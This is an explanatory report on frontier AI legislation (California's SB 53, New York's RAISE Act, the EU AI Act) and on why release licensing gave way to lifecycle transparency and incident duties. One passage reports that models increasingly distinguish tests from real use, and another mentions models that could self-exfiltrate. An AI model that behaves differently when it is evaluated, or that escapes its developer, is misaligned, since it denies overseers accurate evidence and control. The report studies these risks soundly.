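# From Licensing to Lifecycle Transparency and Incident Reporting in Frontier AI Law

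## Release gates, lifecycle duties and the laws in question

Frontier AI law governs companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It deals with large-scale harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human direction. The leading proposals in 2023 would have required a licence or other official approval before release. The laws that followed, chiefly California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, let developers decide whether to release a model, but require them to assess risks repeatedly, disclose how they do so and report certain incidents to the authorities.

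A popular explanation for the change is that models kept gaining abilities after their main training, including some their developers had not predicted, which made a single inspection before release seem like the wrong tool. This explanation is often accompanied by the claim that duties which continue after release suit such gains better. Either claim could be true without the other, and both depend on what the laws require and of whom.

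### Four legal tools

Legal controls on a product differ in who makes the decision and when. Under a licence, the company applies to a public authority, which must examine and approve the product before release. Under a self-applied gate, the developer judges its own model before release, against criteria it has written or accepted, and must hold the model back if it fails. Both are release gates, because the law makes release depend on meeting a condition.

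A disclosure duty requires the developer to publish certain information or give it to officials, who may or may not be able to act on it. The duty itself does not restrict the model's release. When something goes wrong, an incident duty requires the developer to tell an authority within a fixed time. Lifecycle duties are obligations that continue or recur during a model's training, internal use, release and later changes. They include incident duties and recurring disclosure duties.

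Medicines are subject to all four tools. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before its maker can sell it, which is a licence. The maker's own quality-control staff must then check every batch and reject any that fail written specifications, which is a self-applied gate. The maker must also print the known risks in the labelling and report any side effect that is both serious and unexpected to the FDA within 15 days of learning of it. The later duties are still needed after approval. The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999, but Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a later trial linked long-term use to heart attacks and strokes.

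So a legislature can require monitoring after release without giving up approval before it. The comparison with drugs fails in one respect, though, because a Vioxx tablet from 2004 was chemically the same as one from 1999, whereas a developer can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools within weeks of releasing it.

Neither the two state laws nor the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models require developers to obtain a licence. SB 53, whose text is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model. This is a disclosure duty, though its timing can look like a release gate, because a developer can meet it with an alarming report as well as a reassuring one.

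SB 53 also requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a developer's framework rules out releasing a model that fails a certain test, that rule becomes a legally binding release gate that the developer applies itself. But the statute only requires the framework to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding on deployment, and does not specify a result that must stop a release. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary companion to the AI Act, is stricter. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign it commit to proceed with development and deployment only if they find the risks acceptable, a judgment each company still makes itself.

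### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and a California Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch". The Act took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so as of early December 2026 it has been in force for eleven months.

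Several bodies share supervision in California. The Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. The attorney general can sue over violations. Neither is responsible for approving models before release. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes a system in which companies choose their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check the claims. The report says California still has to strengthen the expertise and institutions needed for these checks. The Office of Emergency Services' first yearly summary of incidents is not due until 2027, so eleven months after the law took effect, there is little official evidence by which to judge it.

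New York took longer to finalize its law. The legislature passed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. She had negotiated changes with lawmakers, and on March 27, 2026, she signed a "chapter amendment" containing the final version, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed the operative article of the 2025 act and replaced it with a new one, much of it taken word for word from SB 53. Many descriptions of the RAISE Act date from 2025 and cover provisions that never took effect.

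Under the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, administers the RAISE Act and can write rules for it. The attorney general can bring civil actions. The office is called DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The office opened a registration portal on November 10. A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act, whose leader was still hiring staff, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and large developers must register by the same date.

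Registration in New York has the form of a release gate. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, but not what its models can do. *S. 8828* gives the office no safety test to apply before it accepts a filing, so a company cannot fail registration because its model is dangerous.

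Illinois has enacted the third state law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats the three statutes as variations on the same combination of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Federal policy puts all three at some risk. President Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and announced a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with it, as Spangler reports. A court ruling or an act of Congress could displace a state statute, though an executive order alone does not repeal one.

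### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. It entered into force on August 1, 2024 and applies in stages. The rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other firms' products, began to apply on August 2, 2025. According to the timetable on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, require access to a model or order a recall. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises compliance.

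Two articles of the Act contain most of the binding duties. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The requirements are lighter for open-source models. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. These providers must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

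Articles 53 and 55 are short and general. The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns them into detailed commitments. Its transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and its safety and security chapter to Article 55. Signing is voluntary. Until a formal European standard exists, both articles allow a provider to rely on an approved code to show that it complies. A provider that does not sign need not follow the code's procedures, but it has the same legal duties and must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means.

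The self-applied gate comes from the code, in which signatories promise to proceed only if risks are acceptable. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but has no explicit rule that they must stop if the risks are unacceptable. A company that has not signed the code could argue that it meets Article 55 in another way, and the Commission would have to decide whether it does. Signatories also send the AI Office a confidential safety report, called a Model Report, before they place a model on the market, but they do not have to wait for the Office to approve it.

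| Instrument | Adopted | Applies from | Status on December 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration open, duties not yet in force |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force August 1, 2024 | August 2, 2025; older models August 2, 2027 | Binding, and enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
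| EU code of practice | July 2025 | On signature | Voluntary |

### Which models and companies the laws reach

The state laws and the AI Act identify models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Lawmakers use compute as a proxy for capabilities, which worry them but can't be measured before a model exists, whereas a developer knows roughly how much compute it will buy. California and New York define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that threshold.

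Much of the recent progress in AI has come from work done after a model's first large training run, so it matters which operations count toward the total. Post-training is any training after that run, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good results. Scaffolding is software around a model, such as tools, memory and repeated calls, that lets it do more without retraining. A reasoning model is one trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, so that more computation at the time of use can give better answers.

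SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations covers both the original training run and the compute "for any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The RAISE Act has the same wording. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold. SB 53 can also apply before training ends, because its definition of a developer includes anyone who has started to train a frontier model and "intends to use" that much compute.

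The definition does not include computation at the time of use. Better scaffolding or longer reasoning on each question can make a model more capable without adding to its training total, so a model below 10^26 can improve in these ways and stay outside the law. Coverage does not change for a model already above that threshold.

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another route to high capability at lower cost. The original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model, as well as those that passed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The 2026 amendment removed both the distillation rule and the cost test, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A distilled model is now covered only if it passes 10^26 operations, like any other model.

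The wording is also unclear about whether the law covers a firm that fine-tunes a model somebody else trained. The compute total includes the original training run, which suggests that it does. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that the original developer's compute does not count.

A company that passes the compute test counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about a new model, but only large ones must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A well-funded new laboratory with little revenue could therefore train a model as powerful as any on the market and owe only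 the lighter duties. In SB 53's opening findings, the California legislature accepts that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower and has no revenue test. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that place it in the systemic-risk class. The provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would be subject to Article 55 in the EU, unless its provider rebutted the presumption, but would not count as a frontier model in California or New York.

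A fixed threshold will become outdated as training methods change, and SB 53 makes limited provision for this. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders could verify this. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an earlier draft would have let the attorney general change the definitions directly. Under the final law, the department can only advise, and changing the threshold requires a new act of the legislature.

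## The argument from surprising capabilities

Lawmakers relied on compute thresholds because it is hard to know in advance what a model will be able to do. In 2023, this difficulty was also a leading argument for controlling release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out the argument at length. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them necessarily endorsed every claim. They suggested 10^26 operations as one possible cut-off, which California and New York later adopted.

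### The 2023 argument

Their reasoning comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. A general-purpose model can have dangerous capabilities that its developer did not predict and does not find in testing.
2. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing it.
3. Capabilities spread quickly, through open release, imitation or theft, to people whom regulators cannot reach.
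4. Some of the resulting harms could be so severe that penalties afterwards would come too late.
5. Self-regulation by companies is unlikely to give enough protection.

The law should therefore make developers test each model for dangerous capabilities before release and base their decision on whether and how to release it on the results. For the riskiest models, governments may also need to require a licence.

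Part of the evidence for surprise was that larger models had suddenly become able to do modular arithmetic, unscramble words and answer questions in Farsi. Testing could also miss capabilities, since a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to try them all. Users had found, for instance, that asking a model to reason step by step made it much better at some problems. On the spread of capabilities, Anderljung and colleagues pointed to LLaMA, which Meta shared only with approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week, users had posted it on several websites.

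These premises make a better case for testing than for licensing. Licensing also requires an authority that can judge the tests, and the paper warned that a regulator without enough expertise might serve the industry it oversees. The paper supported licensing only for the highest-risk activities, where the evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. It said a licence could be an excessive burden for the models of 2023.

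The premise that capabilities can surprise developers also weakens the case for relying on approval before release. If a developer can miss a dangerous capability, so can a licensing authority, and a model that passes may still be dangerous. The paper's early case for licensing addressed this by including lifecycle duties. Developers would repeat a lighter risk assessment on released models, for example every three months, and keep the ability to withdraw a model at short notice.

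### Whether the jumps are real

Much of the early debate was about sudden jumps in ability as models grew larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, objected that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its average error on each token falls steadily as the model grows. They approximate this error as (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The probability p of getting a token right therefore rises smoothly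 towards 1. But if a test gives credit only when all k tokens of an answer are right, the score is roughly p^k, which stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply.

Suppose a model is tested on sums with five-digit answers, where each digit is one token. If it gets each digit right half the time, it gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 80% accuracy per digit, it gets 33% of answers right, and at 95% it gets 77%. If the researcher counts wrong digits instead, the average number per answer falls gradually from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25.

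Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family. On two arithmetic tasks, the apparent jump disappeared when they scored the same outputs by how far they were from the right answer. When they kept the strict scoring but used more test questions, even the small models performed above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer said that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities.

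That goes too far if the worry is about danger. As Anderljung and colleagues replied, all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter. A program meant to break into a computer either works or it doesn't, and a defender gains little from learning that last year's model got all but a few tokens right. A forecaster also has to choose the right smooth measure in advance, from several that give different predictions.

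Smooth measures can also mislead. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argued this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* about the Brier score, one of the metrics that had made jumps disappear. The score measures the squared distance between the probabilities a model assigns and the correct answer, so lower is better. Suppose a test has four options per question and each is correct equally often. A model that always puts full confidence in option A scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, although neither uses any information from the questions. A steady improvement in the score can therefore hide the point at which a model starts to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

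Later work suggests that performance is often hard to predict even when it doesn't jump dramatically. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether performance followed a simple curve as models got better at predicting text. It did on 18 of them (39%). On the rest, it fell, went up and down, improved suddenly, or was too noisy to show a clear trend. Only some of these patterns are the kind of surprise that worries regulators, but all of them make forecasts less reliable.

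The most encouraging result for forecasters comes from *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026). Small models score near zero on hard tests, which leaves no trend to extend. The researchers therefore gave the models hints, such as part of a worked solution, and measured how accuracy rose with both model size and the amount of help. They used that pattern to predict how larger models would do without help. Using only models trained with up to 10^20 operations, they predicted the score of a model trained with 10^23 on a set of school mathematics problems to within 3 percentage points. A standard forecast was 13 points too low. Across the models and tests studied, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

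So developers may be able to foresee more than they could in 2023. But the method needs a known task, a family of similar models, and either correct solutions or a stronger model to supply the hints. Developers can't use it to predict an ability that nobody has thought to test. A forecast made under fixed test conditions also doesn't cover what the model will do once somebody gives it better tools.

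### Gains after the first training run

In their 2023 argument, Anderljung and colleagues already listed fine-tuning, better prompts, external tools and programs built around a model as ways it could gain capabilities after release. They did not have a measure of how much these methods add.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. They took a model's score with an improvement, estimated how much training compute a model without the improvement would need to match it, and divided that by the compute actually used. For example, researchers fine-tuned a small model, Toolformer, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On some benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain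 was at least 20.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as share of original training compute | Running cost, as multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use several tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | More than 13 on question answering | About 0.01% | 1 |
| Prompting to think step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
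| Scaffolding that turns the model into an agent | More than 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second model | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |

Most of the improvements studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. GPT-4's training compute is estimated to have cost about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Far more people can afford these amounts than can afford to train a frontier model.

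The figures are rough and describe the models of their time. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. A technique that improves one benchmark score as much as 20 times the training compute would also doesn't make a model as good overall as one trained with that extra compute, because many improvements help only with particular tasks. Fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions improved its instruction-following as much as increasing its training compute more than 3,900-fold would have, but didn't improve its performance on many other language benchmarks.

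Developers now rely on such methods much more. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that improvements used to come largely from bigger training runs, which still help, but increasingly come from post-training and extra computation at the time of use. A regulator can therefore learn less about any particular model from its training compute. Recent studies cited in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that post-training leads to large differences between models trained with similar amounts of compute.

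Reasoning models can be improved much further after the first training run than other models can. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety documents, therefore criticized one developer for giving too little detail on how its assessments account for such improvements.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect on testing. It evaluates up to 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on seven benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine, expert knowledge and cyberattacks. Each model could use far more tokens than usual on a task, summarize its earlier work when its context window filled up, and submit new answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the limit was 5 million tokens per attempt instead of a typical 64,000.

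Scores on several benchmarks, including the cyber tests, kept rising well past the usual budget limits. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks more reliably. A test with a small, fixed budget can therefore understate the capabilities of each new generation by more than the last. In the cyber tests, the models received feedback on whether each attempt had succeeded, which makes the task easier, though a real attacker would often have that information too.

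This kind of surprise is partly avoidable. The model already had the ability when it was tested, and a developer willing to put more resources into testing could have found it. McFadyen and colleagues measured how misleading a minimal test can be. They did not show that a model changes unpredictably after release. Their techniques were also deliberately simple, so a determined user with better scaffolding might get more out of the same models.

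Bengio and colleagues note that benchmark scores also often seem to overstate how useful a model is in practice, because real tasks are messier. They report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected however much computation the tester allows.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

The most prominent recent example of a sudden gain is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Anthropic described a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. It gave selected organizations access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their systems.

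Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviews the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits known flaws, so the evidence for a jump is strongest for that skill.

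The evidence is less clear for finding new flaws. Among 21 large organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. In curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

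The British government's AI Security Institute reached a similar view in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which described the model as a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly.

Mythos Preview is weaker evidence for the revised argument than it may seem, because neither evaluation shows whether the jump came from post-training, a larger initial training run, or both. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argued that the model fits the earlier trend after accounting for its greater size and the time elapsed. If he is right, the case is closer to the 2023 argument about scale. Anthropic also announced the ability while limiting access to the model, so it was not first discovered after a general release.

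The case does show how quickly a test result can go out of date. Some evaluators had an early version of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI found very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. The version that went to Project Glasswing was much stronger. In 3 of 10 attempts, it completed one of the AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks, which no other model had completed. Anyone who relied on results from the early version would have underestimated the model that organizations received.

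### One revised argument, two conclusions

With this evidence, the argument no longer depends on sudden jumps with scale:

1. What a model can do depends on its post-training, tools, scaffolding and computation at the time of use, as well as on its first training run.
2. These can change after a test, often cheaply, and users can change some of them without the developer.
3. A test covers one version of a model under one set of conditions, so a pass does not show that the model will remain safe.
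4. Misuse is still hard to prevent, capabilities still spread, and some harms would still be too severe to repair afterwards.

Therefore a single test before release, passed once and never repeated, is not enough.

The premise about surprise has changed most. In 2023 the leading examples were abilities that appeared as models grew, whereas the revised argument relies more on how people improve a model after training. The objection about metrics therefore matters less, because a cheap improvement can make a model dangerous even if every score rises smoothly. The premise about misuse is unchanged, but the premise about spread is now broader, since people who obtain a model can also improve it.

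Bengio and colleagues state most of these premises. They say that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, that pre-release tests do not reliably predict risk, and that this testing has become harder. But they make no policy recommendations, and the premises alone do not settle what a law should require.

One conclusion is that developers should check their models whenever they change them substantially and at regular intervals in between. This makes use of evidence that doesn't exist on release day, such as a new prompting technique or an unexpected use. It also avoids holding back a model because of improvements that may never come. But it means that some dangerous capabilities will be discovered only when the model is already in use.

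The other conclusion is that the release gate should be stricter. If later improvements will make a model more capable, a developer or regulator can require a margin of safety at release. Davidson and colleagues suggested such a "safety buffer", with protective measures starting below the capability level considered dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at the level normally reached with 10^27 training operations, and later improvements might be equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute. The gate would then have to stop any model that performs like one trained with more than 2 × 10^26 operations. If the improvements turned out to be equivalent to a 20-fold increase, a model could pass the gate and still become dangerous.

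Lawmakers choosing between a stricter gate and repeated checks face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. A stricter gate means acting on a guess about future capability gains, and repeated checks mean waiting for some of those gains to appear. A law could require both, as Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023, but lawmakers would still have to decide how much risk to accept at release.

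A check made after a model's release is more useful if the developer can still undo the release. If the model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can restrict it or shut it off after a bad result, provided somebody notices the problem in time. If the developer has published the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy, it cannot recall them, and a later check can only warn people about the danger.

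## Licensing and release bans that were proposed and dropped

Between 2023 and 2025, American companies and lawmakers proposed several release gates for frontier models. Most of the proposals combined these gates with checks after release. They differed on who should decide, what the test should be and when it should apply. None of the gates is in force today.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

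On May 16, 2023, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senator Lindsey Graham noted that building a nuclear power plant requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether AI tools should also need a licence. According to the hearing record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman said yes and agreed that the licensing agency should be able to revoke a licence.

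Altman wanted a new agency to license any effort above a certain level of capability and to enforce safety standards. SecurityWeek reported that the agency would block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy themselves and escape from the developer's computers. Altman told the senators that a threshold based on training compute would be the easiest to define, but that one based on capabilities, such as the ability to help create new biological agents, would be better.

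Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) was less definite, suggesting that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold. Registration can be much weaker than licensing, because an agency that only keeps a register has no grounds for rejecting a dangerous model. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, an article from the same week, argued that the licensing proposal was not ready.

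Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who also testified, wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any widespread deployment, such as the launch of a product to 100 million people. He wanted an agency to monitor products after release, with the power to recall them. Christina Montgomery of IBM, another witness, opposed a new agency and preferred to rely on existing regulators, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses of AI. When Graham pressed her on licences, she said some tools might need one. Several senators from both parties backed a new federal agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

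Nine days later, Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* proposed licences for developers of the most capable models. A developer would have to notify the government before large training runs, assess the model for dangerous capabilities and have internal and outside experts test it before release. Monitoring would continue afterwards. Microsoft also proposed a separate licence for the data centres that run such models, which would have given a regulator some control over a model after its release.

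In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and senior Republican of the subcommittee that had heard Altman testify, published a one-page framework for an AI law. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would have to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a licence. To keep it, they would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting of harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants.

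These conditions mostly concern how a company works. The framework set no level of danger at which the oversight body would refuse a licence. A company could have had all four programmes and still released a model with a dangerous ability that it had missed in testing. Marcus's review would have checked each product, while the senators' licence was closer to a bank's licence, which depends on the bank's controls and does not require the regulator to approve every loan.

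In 2023, between the Microsoft and Senate plans, Anderljung and colleagues argued for licensing the riskiest models. Congress enacted none of these proposals. By May 2025, Altman had changed position. Fortune (2025) described his testimony that month as "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance, and an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* reports that Altman called requiring government approval before release "disastrous".

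### California's SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have made it illegal for a developer to release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill would not have required developers to get a licence or an agency's approval for their models.

The bill defined critical harm to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model's conduct, with limited human oversight, that would be a crime if a person did it. The rules applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and to some expensive fine-tuned versions of those models.

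The release ban was one of a series of duties that began before training:

1. Before training a covered model, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft and make sure that it could shut the model down completely.
2. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place.
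3. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or put it to such use.
4. Every year, the developer had to re-evaluate its procedures and safeguards. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor each year to check that it was complying.
5. If a safety incident occurred, the developer had 72 hours to report it to the attorney general.

The developer would have applied the release test itself, but the legislature had set the standard, and a court could have disagreed with the developer's judgment. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation, or to impose a penalty if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The auditor would have checked compliance with the law, but the developer would not have needed the auditor's consent to release a model.

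SB 1047's ban covered derivatives of a model, including copies that somebody had modified or combined with other software. The safety protocol had to explain how the developer's tests addressed the risks of such modifications. A developer therefore could not satisfy the bill just by showing that a model was safe at the end of its first training run.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large models whether or not people used them in risky settings. The RAISE Act drew on lessons from that bill's failure, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. Its sponsors still kept the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

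### The deployment ban in the RAISE Act

The version of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical ..." (section 1421). A separate clause required the developer to put appropriate safeguards against that risk in place before deployment.

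Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. If another person caused the harm, the developer's activities counted as a cause only if those activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

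The ban covered internal use as well as public release. The original act defined "deploy" as using a frontier model or making it available to others, with exceptions for developing the model, evaluating models and complying with the law. A company would have been deploying an unreleased model if its staff used it to write software for the company's other products. It would have broken the law if that use created an unreasonable risk.

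Accounts of the clause differ on who would have judged the risk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says the act prohibited releasing a model "that the developer determined would create" such a risk. Those words, which do not appear in the act, would have let a developer avoid the ban by concluding that its model was safe. Under the actual wording, the developer would have made the first judgment, because no agency had to approve the model. But the attorney general could have sued, and a court would then have decided whether the risk was unreasonable. The court could have imposed a fine and issued an injunction, an order to stop the violation.

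The act still contained the ban when Governor Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025 (Orrick, *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law*). In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

The changes she negotiated removed the ban. The amending bill, S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), deleted the clause along with the rest of the original article. The new article does not ban deploying a dangerous model or use the phrase "unreasonable risk". The official text of section 1421, *Transparency requirements* (New York State Senate, 2026), has no such ban either.

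| | As passed in June 2025 | After the March 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on deployment that creates an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Safeguards before deployment | Must be appropriate to prevent unreasonable risk | Developer must describe its own approach and follow it |
| Meaning of "deploy" | Includes the developer's own use, with exceptions | Only making the model available to others |
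| What the testing procedure must consider | Misuse, modification, more computation, added software, loss of control, use in building another frontier model | Thresholds that the developer defines |
| Court order to stop a violation | Expressly available | Not mentioned in the new article |

MultiState reports that the governor's amendments to New York's RAISE Act removed its deployment ban, but readers of legal summaries could easily miss the deletion. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists three changes, to the act's scope, fines and starting date, and says that the core transparency requirements remain largely intact. That is a fair description of those requirements, but it does not cover the deployment ban, which was a different kind of rule.

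Suppose a developer finds that its model gives real help to people trying to make a biological weapon. It adds some filters, decides they are good enough and releases the model. Under the original act, the attorney general could have argued in court that the filters were inadequate and the release illegal, even if nobody had been hurt. Under the amended act, the attorney general would need to show a different violation, such as a missing report, a misleading statement or a breach of the developer's own framework. If the developer described its tests honestly and followed a permissive framework, the release does not violate the act. Other laws, such as those on negligence, still apply.

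The amended article follows SB 53 on deployment decisions and requires developers only to describe their process. The legislature's findings mention developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models", but the findings explain the law's purpose and do not impose a duty.

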